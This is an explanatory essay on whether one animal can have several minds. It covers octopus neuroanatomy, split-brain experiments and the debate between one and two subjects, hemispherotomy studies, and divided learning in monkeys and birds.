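# Can one animal have several minds? Octopuses, divided brains and personal identity

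## What does it mean to ask how many minds an animal has?

About 350 million of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms, as Carls-Diamante notes in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022). This anatomy has led philosophers and biologists to ask whether an octopus is one conscious individual or several that share a body. Birch, Schnell and Clayton wondered in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020) whether it might have two conscious perspectives on the world, or even nine, one for the central brain and one for each arm. They asked a similar question about birds, which have nothing like the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain. Surgeons have also cut that bundle in some people with severe epilepsy. All these cases involve a single living body, and the dispute is over whether it has one mind, two, nine, or no definite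 number.

The idea that one body could hold two minds is older than any of the relevant experiments. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, traces it to a nineteenth-century dispute over materialism, the view that the mind is the brain. Opponents argued that the mind cannot be the brain, because the brain is double and the mind is plainly single. The physician Arthur Wigan accepted materialism and argued in 1844 that everybody has two minds. He had read reports of people who lost almost an entire hemisphere and carried on reasonably well, and he thought nobody could do that with half a mind. Most materialists of the time said instead that the corpus callosum makes the brain one organ. From this, the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted in 1860 that cutting the corpus callosum would divide the self into two, as cutting a worm in half makes two worms.

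Wigan wrote about minds, and Fechner about the soul or self. Later writers speak of subjects or persons. These words refer to different things, and an animal may not have the same number of each.

### Five things one might count

*Organisms* are living bodies. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, called an animal "a living organized body", and most animals are easy to count this way. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, mention harder cases, including sponges, lichen and birch forests whose trees share their roots. A botanist might count such a forest as one organism or as hundreds, but it presumably has no minds either way.

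A *mind* is a system of mental states that act on one another directly. When someone sees a brown dog, the sight directly produces the belief that a dog is there. One person's beliefs affect another's only through speech, gesture or other behaviour. Schechter illustrates how the number of minds and the number of persons might differ with a split-brain patient, someone whose corpus callosum surgeons have cut. The patient looks at the middle of a screen while the word KEY flashes on the left and RING on the right, so that each word reaches mainly the opposite hemisphere. He says that he saw "ring". His left hand picks out a picture of a key, his right hand picks out a picture of a ring, and neither hand chooses the keyring. Schechter concludes that he has two minds, because what one hemisphere takes in has little direct effect on the other, but that he remains one person. Most philosophers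 who have written on the case reject one of these two claims.

A *subject of experience* is whatever has conscious experiences, so that there is something it is like to be it. Many mental states are not conscious. In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) cite a patient known as P.S., whose brain damage left her unaware of things on one side. When she was shown pictures of two houses, one with flames on the side she did not consciously see, she consistently preferred to live in the other. Something in her registered the flames and influenced her choice. Gottlieb and Fischer infer that there could be creatures whose mental states are all unconscious, and that these creatures would have minds without being subjects. The inference is reasonable, but it goes beyond the case, because P.S. was herself conscious. Some philosophers also doubt that unconscious perception is as common as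 the experiments suggest.

A *self* is a subject or agent that marks itself off from the rest of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry avoids the word because writers often use it with no clear meaning, but students of animal behaviour have given it a more definite use. *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) separates the self from consciousness and includes among its elements the bodily processes by which an organism distinguishes itself from everything else, which even very simple nervous systems support. A worm that recoiled when another creature touched it, but ignored the same pressure when its own crawling caused it, would be treating one body as its own, whether or not it felt anything. It might therefore have a minimal self without containing a subject.

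A *person*, in Locke's sense, is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. If mice feel pain, a mouse in pain is a subject. But nothing suggests that it thinks about its past self, so it would be one organism and one subject but not a person. An octopus may well not be a person either, so someone who thinks an octopus has nine minds need not think it is nine people.

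### When experiences belong together

Of these, subjects of experience are the hardest to count, because nobody can observe one from outside. Philosophers usually start with the experiences and ask which ones go together.

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "conscious" that matter here. A mental state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you feel a pain in the shoulder or see a red book. Digestion usually doesn't feel like anything. A state is *access-conscious* if its content is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. In people the two nearly always occur together, but the first is defined by how a state feels and the second by what it does.

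Gottlieb and Fischer describe a man named Carmichael who walks into a jazz club, smells cigar smoke, hears a trumpet play middle C and sees a man at the piano. Describing each experience separately would leave something out, because there is also something it is like for Carmichael to have all three at once. If instead a deaf guest smelled the smoke and a guest with a heavy cold heard the trumpet, both experiences would occur in the club, but neither guest would have them together.

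In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) gave the definitions that most later writers use. Two conscious states are *phenomenally unified* if the subject has a joint experience of them, meaning that there is something it is like to be in both together, and this includes what it is like to be in each. If one state has the content P (there is smoke) and another has the content Q (there is a trumpet), they are *access-unified* if and only if the conjunction, P and Q, is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Carmichael meets this condition too, because he could mention the smoke and the trumpet in one sentence, or move to a table where he will get less of one and more of the other, even if he does neither.

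Bayne and Chalmers argue that access unity can fail while phenomenal unity survives, and their main evidence is an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds. After the letters had vanished, a tone indicated which row to report. Viewers got an average of 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row was chosen, so nearly ten of the twelve letters must have been available just before the tone sounded. When asked for the whole array, they managed only 4.5. On the natural reading, viewers could access any one row but not all the rows together, because reports have to pass through a bottleneck. Yet they presumably had a single experience of the whole array, however sharp or hazy the letters looked, and it included the experience of each row. Bayne and Chalmers admit another reading, on which viewers briefly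 have access to everything and lose it in the act of reporting. They reply that their argument only requires that a mind could have such a bottleneck.

This matters for animals because an experimenter who watches what an octopus or a pigeon does with two pieces of information is testing access, and can only infer whether the animal's experiences are phenomenally unified. Schechter makes this inference for split-brain patients, concluding that where the two hemispheres cannot pool their information, their experiences are not unified either, but Bayne and Chalmers do not. Sperling's result shows that the inference can fail, though his experiment differs from the split-brain case. His viewers had too many letters to report, whereas KEY and RING are two short words, so lack of capacity can hardly be what stops a patient from putting them together.

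Bayne and Chalmers also cautiously defend a *unity thesis*: necessarily, all the phenomenal states that a subject has at one time are phenomenally unified. If they are right, two simultaneous experiences that are not unified must belong to different subjects, which could help in counting subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) reports that the philosopher Christopher Hill, despite trying hard, cannot find in himself a single experience that encompasses the rest; Bayne answers that one can be found. *On Bayne and Chalmers’ Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects that the thesis depends on the word "subject", which its usual formulation leaves undefined, and that every plausible definition makes the thesis trivially true.

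Anyone who counts minds by the unity of experiences has already taken a view about what a subject is. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, for instance, define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences all unified with one another, as large as it can be. On that definition, no subject could be disunified. If "subject" instead means the whole animal, the claim that a subject's experiences are always unified has real content, but it can't be used to find two subjects in one animal, because there is one by definition. Counting by unity may also fail to give a whole number. Some philosophers allow for partial unity, in which one experience is unified with a second and the second with a third, but the first and third are not unified with each other.

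### One subject per animal, or several

People ordinarily count conscious subjects by counting animals, so two pigs in a pen are two subjects that can feel the cold. Gottlieb and Fischer use the term *multitudes view* for the contrary claim that in some nonhuman groups, such as species or families, each normal adult houses more than one conscious subject at a time by default.

That definition excludes several cases. Split-brain patients could not establish the view even if each of them contained two subjects, since they are human and a surgeon produced their condition. An animal that had two subjects only while an experimenter showed different things to its two eyes would not count either, because "default condition" means roughly the way the animal lives in the wild. The subjects must also exist at the same time, so an animal whose subjects took turns would not qualify. Finally, the subjects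 must be conscious, so nine unconscious control systems in an octopus would not count as nine subjects.

Gottlieb and Fischer deliberately use "house" loosely. The subjects might be parts of the animal, or might make it up in some other way. But they hold that if an animal houses several subjects, it has an experience only because something within it has that experience. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. Michelangelo's *David* and the block of marble that constitutes it are both more than six feet tall, but the statue has its height because the marble does. The marble would have been that tall even if nobody had made a statue of it. In the same way, an octopus that housed several subjects would have its experiences *derivatively*, through subjects that had them in their own right.

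Suppose an octopus contained one subject in its brain that saw a crab and another in an arm that tasted it. It would be true that the octopus saw the crab and that it tasted the crab, but no subject would experience seeing and tasting it together. Everyday statements about what an animal feels therefore do not settle whether the multitudes view is correct, because they can be true either way. The number of subjects also matters in practice, because Jeremy Bentham's rule that each should count for one gives every individual equal weight, and applying it to an octopus requires knowing how many individuals it contains.

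Gottlieb and Fischer assume there is always a right answer to how many subjects an animal has, even if nobody can find it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson deny this. They think the processes behind consciousness can overlap and blend into one another, in which case the number of subjects may be indeterminate or not a whole number.

### How many now, and which one later

Asking how many minds an animal has at one moment is different from asking whether the animal on the rock today is the one that was there last week. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on personal identity calls the first the *population* question (how many are there now?) and the second the *persistence* question (what does it take for one of them to go on existing?). Philosophers sometimes speak of "synchronic" and "diachronic" identity instead. These terms may suggest two kinds of identity, but according to the entry there is only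 one, which comes up in two sorts of situation. Carls-Diamante draws a similar distinction for experience, between a *conscious field*, which is everything a creature experiences at one time, and a *conscious stream*, which is the series of its experiences over time.

Fechner's worm shows why it helps to keep the questions separate. After the cut there are two worms, which settles the population question but not whether either is the original worm. Well-known theories of personal identity mostly address persistence. Animalists, who think that each of us is a biological organism, say that a person lasts as long as the organism does. Defenders of psychological continuity say that a person lasts as long as the right chain of memory, character and intention continues.

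The multitudes view, by contrast, is about how many minds an animal has at one time, and evidence from injured animals is easy to misread as support for it. Gottlieb and Fischer consider the possibility that an intact octopus has one mind, which ceases to exist when its arms are cut off and is replaced by nine new ones, much as an amoeba ceases to exist when it divides. The multitudes view would still be false of such an octopus, because it had only one mind before the cut.

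## Does cutting the link between the brain's hemispheres leave a person with two minds?

Fechner's prediction went untested for decades because no surgeon would cut a healthy person's corpus callosum to settle a philosophical question. The British psychologist William McDougall, who thought the mind was more than the brain, offered to let the physiologist Charles Sherrington cut his own if he ever developed an incurable disease. McDougall expected his consciousness to remain unified. Nobody accepted the offer, as Schechter recounts in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*.

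Surgeons cut the link between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Seizures usually begin in one hemisphere, and when they spread to the other the patient may black out and fall. Around 1940 the surgeon William van Wagenen cut the corpus callosum of about 28 patients to keep the seizures on one side. The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis examined them at length afterwards and found very little wrong. By the middle of the century many scientists believed that the corpus callosum, the largest fibre tract in the brain, did almost nothing.

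Schechter thinks that van Wagenen probably left some of the fibres uncut, and that Akelaitis had no way to test one hemisphere at a time. Roger Sperry and Ronald Myers found a way to do this in cats and monkeys in the 1950s. Each eye normally sends signals to both hemispheres, so they cut the crossing point of the optic nerves as well as the corpus callosum, which left each eye connected only to the hemisphere on its own side. They could then train an animal to pick Os over Xs with its left eye open and Xs over Os with its right eye open, and neither lesson interfered with the other.

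In 1962 the surgeon Philip Vogel revived the operation in humans, with Bill Jenkins as the patient. A psychologist who knew nothing of the animal work gave Jenkins a standard test of arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern. Using both hands, he scored zero. Joseph Bogen, Vogel's colleague, and Michael Gazzaniga, a student of Sperry's, persuaded the psychologist to let Jenkins use one hand at a time, and he did well with his left hand alone.

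Vogel cut several smaller nerve bundles along with the corpus callosum. Later surgeons usually cut only the corpus callosum, and often only part of it. None of these operations separates the hemispheres from the brainstem and other structures beneath them, which both hemispheres still use.

### What the patients do

Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and it receives fine touch from that hand and visual information from the opposite side of space. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech. To reach only the right hemisphere, an experimenter therefore asks the patient to stare at a mark in the middle of a screen, flashes a picture to the left of the mark, and asks the patient to answer with the left hand.

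In an experiment Sperry described in 1968, a dollar sign appears on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient says he saw a question mark, and when the experimenter asks about the left side, he says he saw nothing. He then closes his eyes, takes a pencil in his left hand to draw what he saw, and draws a dollar sign. With his eyes still shut, he says he has drawn a question mark. He corrects himself only when he looks at the paper, and he may add that he doesn't know why he drew a dollar sign.

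Touch gives a similar result. If a patient feels a pipe with the left hand and a pen with the right, he can draw a pipe with the left hand and can say that he felt a pen. "But it's as if no one felt both objects," Schechter said in *Splitting the difference* (2018), an article from WashU, her university at the time.

There are two ways to explain the dollar sign. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that the sign reached the right hemisphere, which guides the left hand, but not the left hemisphere, which produces speech. The second is that the right hemisphere saw the sign, drew it and knew what it had drawn, while the left hemisphere saw only a question mark and was surprised when the patient's eyes opened. Philosophers disagree over whether the second explanation is literally true or just a vivid shorthand for the first.

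Outside the laboratory most patients seem ordinary, and they report feeling the same as before. In the weeks after surgery some cannot speak, or complain that the left hand won't obey them. Most of these problems pass, though a patient may still find the left hand undoing a shirt that the right hand is buttoning. Textbooks may overstate how ordinary patients' lives are. Schechter cites a study of six patients who all had significant problems at home, and some took hours to make breakfast. But these patients had a history of severe epilepsy and brain surgery, so their problems are weak evidence for a second mind.

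### The argument for two subjects

Schechter's case for two subjects does not rest on odd behaviour at home. It starts from people who have only one working hemisphere:

1. People whom illness or surgery has left with a single working hemisphere are conscious, whether it is the left or the right.
2. Each hemisphere of a split-brain patient, together with the structures beneath it, closely resembles the working brain of such a person. It takes in sights and touches, remembers, and guides a hand. So each of them supports conscious experience.
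3. Experiences that depend on the same hemisphere go together. A patient can compare two shapes when both appear on the same side of the screen.
4. Experiences that depend on different hemispheres do not go together. The patient usually cannot compare a shape on the left with a shape on the right.
5. A split-brain patient therefore has two sets of experiences, each unified within itself but not with the other. Each set amounts to a separate perspective on the world, and separate perspectives belong to separate subjects.

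Schechter calls the two subjects L and R. She thinks that for two perspectives to belong to two subjects, L and R must also be distinct agents, each acting on its own intentions. In her view, at least four of the tested patients, and probably a fifth, had two minds, but a woman known as N.G., whose hemispheres always seemed less independent, did not. One clear case would be enough to show that cutting the link can leave a person with two minds.

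Some early writers, including the neurophysiologist John Eccles, resisted the argument for two minds by holding that only the hemisphere that produces language is conscious. On this view, an unconscious mechanism produces the left hand's drawings. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, replies that this standard would deny consciousness to infants and to people who have lost their language to a stroke. He also cites tests by Sperry and his colleagues in which patients identified pictures and responded to them emotionally about as well with the right hemisphere as with the left.

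The patients' cheating is even better evidence. Suppose an experimenter flashes CAT on the left and asks the patient to name the word. If nobody stops it, the left hand may trace the letters on the back of the right hand, where touch carries them to the hemisphere that can speak. Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, thinks it unlikely that this is a compulsive movement, like those of neurological patients whose hand acts on its own, because the finger writes on the one surface where the message will get through, and not on the table or the left leg. It is hard to see how an unconscious reflex could do this.

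The claim that each half of the patient resembles a person with one hemisphere is weaker, because such a person's brainstem serves that hemisphere alone, whereas L and R share theirs. Schechter accepts that L and R overlap and that some mental states on one side affect the other, but thinks they share too little to be one. Another objection is that if each hemisphere is enough for a subject, everybody might have two, as Wigan believed. The argument doesn't imply this, because the hemispheres of an intact brain share what they take in.

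### Could there be one consciousness after all?

Bayne and Chalmers think that the patient who sees KEY and RING may have a single experience that includes both words, though neither his speech nor either hand can make use of both. In other cases too, a person can apparently use an experience for one purpose and not another. In one experiment that Bayne describes, viewers had to press a button as fast as they could if they saw a certain letter, which the display partly masked. They often pressed it correctly and then apologised for making a mistake, because they thought they had not seen the letter.

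Bayne no longer relies on this proposal for split-brain patients. The people in Sperling's experiment said that they had seen more letters than they could report, but split-brain patients say nothing similar. Bayne also finds it plausible that anyone whose experiences of two words are unified must have an experience of the two words together, and nothing these patients do suggests that they have one. This does not refute the proposal, since an experience that its owner can neither mention nor act on would leave no trace in behaviour. For the same reason, it is hard to see what could support the proposal.

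Others, including the philosophers Charles Marks and Michael Tye, have defended versions of the view that the patient has one consciousness in daily life, which splits only during experiments. Thomas Nagel had already objected in 1971 that sitting in front of a screen doesn't change the patient's brain, and that a theory's convenience isn't reason enough to suppose that a mind repeatedly appears and disappears. Even during the experiment, the patient sits, listens and cooperates like one person.

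Downey (2017) offers an answer to Nagel in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*. In ordinary life a patient constantly moves his head and eyes, so both hemispheres soon receive the same visual information. Downey, following Susan Hurley, argues that once these movements become automatic, they are part of what unifies the patient's consciousness, as the corpus callosum was before surgery. Experimenters prevent these movements by making the patient stare at a cross. But Downey explicitly means access consciousness, so even if he is right, it remains open whether there is something it is like for the patient to see both sides together.

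Bayne himself proposes the *switch model*, in which the patient always has one unified consciousness that moves between the hemispheres. When attention favours the left hemisphere, the patient is conscious of RING, and when it favours the right, he is conscious of KEY. He is never conscious of both at once, but the switches happen so quickly that observers think he is.

The idea comes from the psychologist Jerre Levy. In 1972 she and her colleagues showed patients pictures made of two halves joined down the middle, such as half of one face and half of another. A patient might point to a matching face or name the one he had seen. On the great majority of trials he gave a single answer, and neither his words nor his expression suggested that another part of him disagreed. Levy first concluded that each hemisphere had consciously seen its own half. She later doubted this, because two observers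 who had seen different faces should sometimes have disagreed about the answer.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Six patients could report digits or count dots when these appeared on only one side, whichever side it was, but they missed many when there were some on both sides. Giving one hemisphere a demanding task can also make the other perform worse, which suggests that the hemispheres share a supply of attention. Bayne adds that the deep brain structures that seem to control wakefulness remain whole after the operation.

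If the contents of the patients' consciousness kept changing abruptly, one might expect them to notice, but they rarely mention it. Bayne admits that he has no full answer, but suggests that switches may be uncommon outside the laboratory. He also compares the patients with people who ignore the left side of things after brain damage. When the neurologists Bisiach and Luzzatti asked such people to imagine standing in the cathedral square in Milan, they left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just described, and the contradiction did not trouble them.

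The switch model accounts well for the lack of conflict in Levy's experiments, but it has more difficulty with evidence that both hemispheres can work at once. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which patients searched an array for a target roughly twice as fast when half of the array lay on each side, while people with intact brains gained nothing from the division. In another study, patients remembered two separate sequences of patterns, one on each side, and could match either to a later one, which people with intact brains could not do. Defenders of the switch model can reply that both tasks may be done unconsciously. This is a fair reply, but the same reasoning could be used to dismiss much of the evidence that the right hemisphere is conscious at all, which weakens the case that the switch model is the natural reading of the data.

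Bayne's criticism of the two-subject view has better support. N.G. could not match a pattern under her right hand with one in her left visual field, but she could match a pattern under her left hand with one in her right visual field. Most patients can also compare the size and motion of things on opposite sides of the midline. We would not expect these results if the patients had two entirely separate streams of experience. Such mixed results have led some philosophers to propose that the patients' consciousness is partially unified, and Nagel to doubt that they have any whole number of minds.

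### Answering with either hand

Until 2017 nearly everybody agreed on how split-brain patients behave and argued about what the behaviour meant. Then Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, disputed the accepted account of the behaviour too. They tested two patients, DDC and DDV. Scans confirmed that surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum in both. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes the five experiments as variations on one theme. A shape or picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the patient had to report where or what it was. In other trials something appeared on each side and the patient had to compare the two. Patients answered aloud, with the right hand, or with the left hand.

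Pinto and colleagues found that both patients knew when something had appeared anywhere on the screen, and identified its position, orientation and kind well above chance, whichever way they answered. On the textbook account, they should have been able to respond to something on the left only with the left hand. The finding held even when the patients were confident of their answers, which the team took as a sign that they had consciously seen the object. But the patients could not compare items on opposite sides of the screen. The team concluded that the operation had split their perception but left one conscious perceiver.

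The blogger Neuroskeptic writes in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness* that both patients also said they saw the whole visual field, controlled the whole body and had noticed no second agent since the surgery. This is weak evidence that each patient is one subject, because if there were two, the one that could talk would presumably give Pinto the same answers. In most patients only the left hemisphere speaks in sentences, and Schechter notes in a summary of *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* that patients say "I" about whatever either hand has done. They may say "I didn't mean to do that", but they never blame somebody else.

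Volz and colleagues offered three other ways a patient could answer with the "wrong" hand. Either hemisphere can make simple pointing movements with either hand, so the hemisphere that saw the target may have done the pointing. Rough information about location may also cross through the midbrain, which the surgery leaves intact. And one hemisphere may have learned to pass hints to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which researchers call *cross-cueing*. A patient known as L.B. could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer with larger numbers. He said that he counted silently until one stood out.

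Either hemisphere can control both hands, which can also make it look as though the two share a thought. When one patient saw ARROW on one side and BOW on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as though he had combined the words. But when he saw HOT and DOG, the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and he never drew the food.

Reaction times could help decide between these explanations, because cross-cueing should take time. Pinto's team replied that when patients pointed to a target, they were no slower with the hand on the "wrong" side. Volz and colleagues answered that decades of practice could make cueing very fast, and that the team had published no reaction times for the spoken answers, which pointing with the other hand could not explain. The groups also disagree about the results. Volz and colleagues say that in one experiment the patient could locate things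 through the "wrong" hemisphere but could not identify them, as they would expect from cross-cueing. Pinto and colleagues report above-chance identification in every kind of response.

How information passes between the hemispheres matters to how many minds there are. If the right hemisphere can inform the left only by twitching a muscle, they are communicating somewhat as two people do. If nerves beneath the cortex carry the information straight across, it is easier to think of the hemispheres as one system. We can't tell which route the information took from accurate answers alone.

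Researchers from both camps wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain*, with Schechter and Bayne (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that every patient tested so far could detect and locate things across the whole visual field, but that most could not compare shapes or objects across the midline. They also agreed that there was not enough evidence to say whether consciousness had divided.

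One proposed experiment might settle more. Researchers would ask a patient to choose one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining a particular scene, while a scanner recorded each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres were independent agents, they should often choose differently. Different choices would be hard to reconcile with a single mind, but matching choices would show less, because one hemisphere might have influenced the other.

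They also pointed out that the answer matters to theories of consciousness. According to *global workspace theory*, a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and each hemisphere has frontal regions that could do this on their own. According to *integrated information theory*, a subject exists wherever information is most tightly integrated, which in these patients is within each hemisphere. Both theories therefore seem to imply two subjects. *Recurrent processing theory* separates consciousness from attention and report, so it is compatible with one mind that experiences things it cannot put together. A firm result either way would count against at least one theory, but none of them is well enough established to settle the number of minds in advance.

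### New patients

Surgeons now seldom cut the whole corpus callosum in adults, and most of the famous patients have died, but a new group in Germany has recently become available for study. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people with a complete cut and a man, BT, whose surgeon had left about one centimetre at the back. Scans confirmed the extent of the cuts. In some tasks the same hemisphere received the information and gave the answer, and in others the information had to cross to the other hemisphere. The table shows the number of correct answers out of total trials.

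| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are held up on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Say how many fingers are held up on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Show where a finger was touched, same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show where a finger was touched, other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
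| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The three people with complete cuts did well when one hemisphere could do the whole task, but mostly failed when information had to cross between hemispheres. TJ is the clearest case. She could point correctly with her left hand to where the experimenter had touched it, but when she held an object in that hand, she said she felt nothing. BT, who still had some connecting fibres, did about as well on every task as a person with an intact brain. Those fibres mainly serve vision, so anatomists had expected him to be unable to transfer touch.

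Bekir and colleagues conclude that the classic findings still hold, and that cross-cueing may explain what Pinto saw. Many of the tests had only a few trials, and the experimenters cut some short to spare the patients frustration. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which is a poor basis for saying he could not do it. The contrast between TJ's scores of 26 out of 26 and 4 out of 30 is much harder to dismiss.

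The results need not contradict Pinto's. His patients had their operations decades before testing, while the three patients in Germany with complete cuts had theirs less than three years before. In *Action unity of consciousness* (2025), Schechter observes that the operation first produced two kinds of dissociation and that one of them tends to fade with time. She evidently means the mismatch between what a patient can report with one hand and with the other, or in speech, since Pinto's patients still could not compare the two sides. If the control of action stays integrated, or becomes integrated again, she thinks it would support a different kind of unity from the one philosophers usually discuss. She proposes such a relation and then asks whether it is really a unity of consciousness. The doubt is reasonable, because two rowers can learn to coordinate their strokes without sharing any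 experiences.

Tyler Santander and others scanned BT's brain at rest and found that activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together, much as it does in healthy people. This did not happen in the patients with complete cuts. Bekir and colleagues suspect that below some threshold, the remaining fibres can no longer reorganise to do the work of the severed ones. Time may matter too, since BT was nearly six years past his surgery, while some earlier patients with similar remnants showed deficits within months of theirs. Cutting most of the bridge between the hemispheres evidently need not make two minds. The physical difference between BT and TJ is a strip of tissue about as wide as a fingernail, but on Schechter's account BT would have one mind and TJ probably two.

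*A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness* (2025) takes a position between one consciousness and two. According to this model, experience has local and global layers. The local layers, which concern particular shapes and objects, break apart in a split-brain patient, which is why he can't say whether a picture on the left matches one on the right. The global layers, which take in the scene as a whole, remain unified. So the patient would still experience the left and right sides together, though he could not compare what was in them.

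Like Bayne and Chalmers's proposal, this would let the patient's experience be unified while his judgements are not. Its advantage is that it ties the unity to something measurable, because its main support is that patients keep some shared capacity for attention. But the evidence on attention is mixed. A heavy task for one hemisphere slows the other, yet in the search experiments each hemisphere seemed to scan its own side independently. A shared capacity also would not be enough by itself to show that experience is unified, since two separate minds could draw on the same limited resource and slow each other down.

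### Living cortex that may not be conscious

Schechter's argument begins with people who have only one working hemisphere, some of whom still have the other in their heads. In a *hemispherotomy*, performed mostly on children with severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect all or much of a diseased hemisphere from the rest of the brain and leave it in place. The disconnected tissue keeps its blood supply and stays alive, but it receives almost no sensory input and cannot move any muscles. The child recovers and talks, using the other hemisphere. No behavioural test can reveal whether the isolated side has experiences.

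Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared scalp recordings of electrical activity from ten awake children before surgery and at least six months after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back in three. Afterwards, the isolated cortex produced large waves of less than two cycles per second, like those of deep sleep. The team also measured how steeply signal strength falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. The fall is steeper in sleep and under anaesthesia, and some doctors use it as an indicator of consciousness. It became steeper on the isolated side in all ten children, reaching values between those of two stages of deep sleep in a comparison group of 44 healthy children. Activity on the connected side still resembled wakefulness.

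The finding makes it less likely that a second, silent subject lies beside the one who talks. Colombo and colleagues rightly call their conclusion provisional. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report experiences, so slow waves do not prove that there were none. The hemispheres were also diseased, and their recordings resembled light sleep even before surgery. Another group had earlier suggested that an isolated hemisphere might be an "island of awareness", perhaps with something like dreams, because brain scans showed that its networks kept their usual resting pattern. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports that the network most active when people are not attending to the outside world also persists. But some of these patterns also survive in coma and under general anaesthesia, so they are poor evidence of consciousness.

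A hemisphere can be alive and active in an organised way, and perhaps feel nothing. The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient may still feel something, since it keeps its connections to the senses, the left hand and the brainstem, and can do things like spell out C-A-T on the back of the patient's other hand. But the recordings do suggest that a hemisphere needs support from deeper structures to be conscious, as Bayne argued in 2008. In split-brain patients, a single set of these structures serves both hemispheres. If they only keep the hemispheres awake, L and R could be two subjects. If they also help to join experiences together, Bayne's single consciousness becomes more plausible. We can't use hemispherotomy to decide between these possibilities, because it cuts a hemisphere off from both the brainstem and the other hemisphere at once.

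## Do birds, dolphins and other animals have naturally divided minds?

Only placental mammals, the group that includes humans, cats and whales, have a corpus callosum. Birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish lack one, as do kangaroos and platypuses. If cutting the corpus callosum can leave a person with two minds, an animal that never had one might have two minds all its life.

Birds are the easiest of these animals to test, because nearly all the nerve fibres from each eye cross to the opposite side of the brain. An experimenter can therefore show something to mainly one hemisphere by covering one eye. Birch and colleagues describe birds as natural split-brains and ask, without claiming that it is so, whether every bird could be "a pair of conscious subjects, intimately cooperating with each other". If so, the consequences would be wider than those of finding two minds in a surgical patient,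 because having two subjects would be normal for thousands of species, as the multitudes view requires.

The label "natural split-brain" is a little misleading, though, because several smaller bundles of fibres still connect the two sides of a bird's brain. One of them, the *anterior commissure*, joins the upper parts of the hemispheres, and humans have it too. Others run lower down, in the brainstem.

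### Two lessons in one monkey

Sperry and Myers had taught their split-brain cats opposite rules, one eye at a time. Such a cat might still have had a single mind that attended to whichever eye was open. In 1962 Colwyn Trevarthen found a way to teach both rules at once, which *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (Sperry, 1977) describes.

Trevarthen had a split-brain monkey look at two panels through polarising filters, so that where its left eye saw a circle, its right eye saw a cross. The monkey got food for pushing the correct panel, so one hemisphere received evidence that circles earned food and the other received evidence that crosses did. The monkey usually worked with one hand, and the hemisphere controlling that hand learned faster. When Trevarthen made the monkey use its other hand and see only through the other eye, it followed the reverse rule, which it had learned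 from the same pushes.

Sperry concluded that, if cats and monkeys are conscious at all, each hemisphere's experiences are cut off from the other's. The experiment is hard to reconcile with Bayne's switch model, in which one consciousness moves between the hemispheres, because both hemispheres learned from a single series of trials. But the monkey's attention may have moved from one hemisphere to the other between trials, which would also explain why one hemisphere learned more slowly. Some of the learning may also have been unconscious.

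A small remaining connection can also prevent the division. Animals could compare things across the midline if the surgeon spared either the anterior commissure or a strand of the corpus callosum about one centimetre wide. Sperry estimated that several hundred thousand fibres survived, while an intact human corpus callosum has more than 200 million. BT, the German patient who kept one centimetre, fits this pattern. A bird's hemispheres might therefore share a good deal of information through a small bundle of fibres, but only experiments on birds can show how much.

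### What the other eye knows

In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler covered one eye of some chickens and taught them to tell two sheets of grey paper apart by their brightness. They could still do it with the other eye. Later researchers, who worked mostly with pigeons, often found no transfer between the eyes, partly because of where the objects appeared in the bird's view. A pigeon uses the lower front part of its view, called the *red field*, to guide its pecking. The *yellow field* covers the sides and the upper front. What a pigeon learns through one eye's red field can transfer to the other's, but transfer between the yellow fields is rare.

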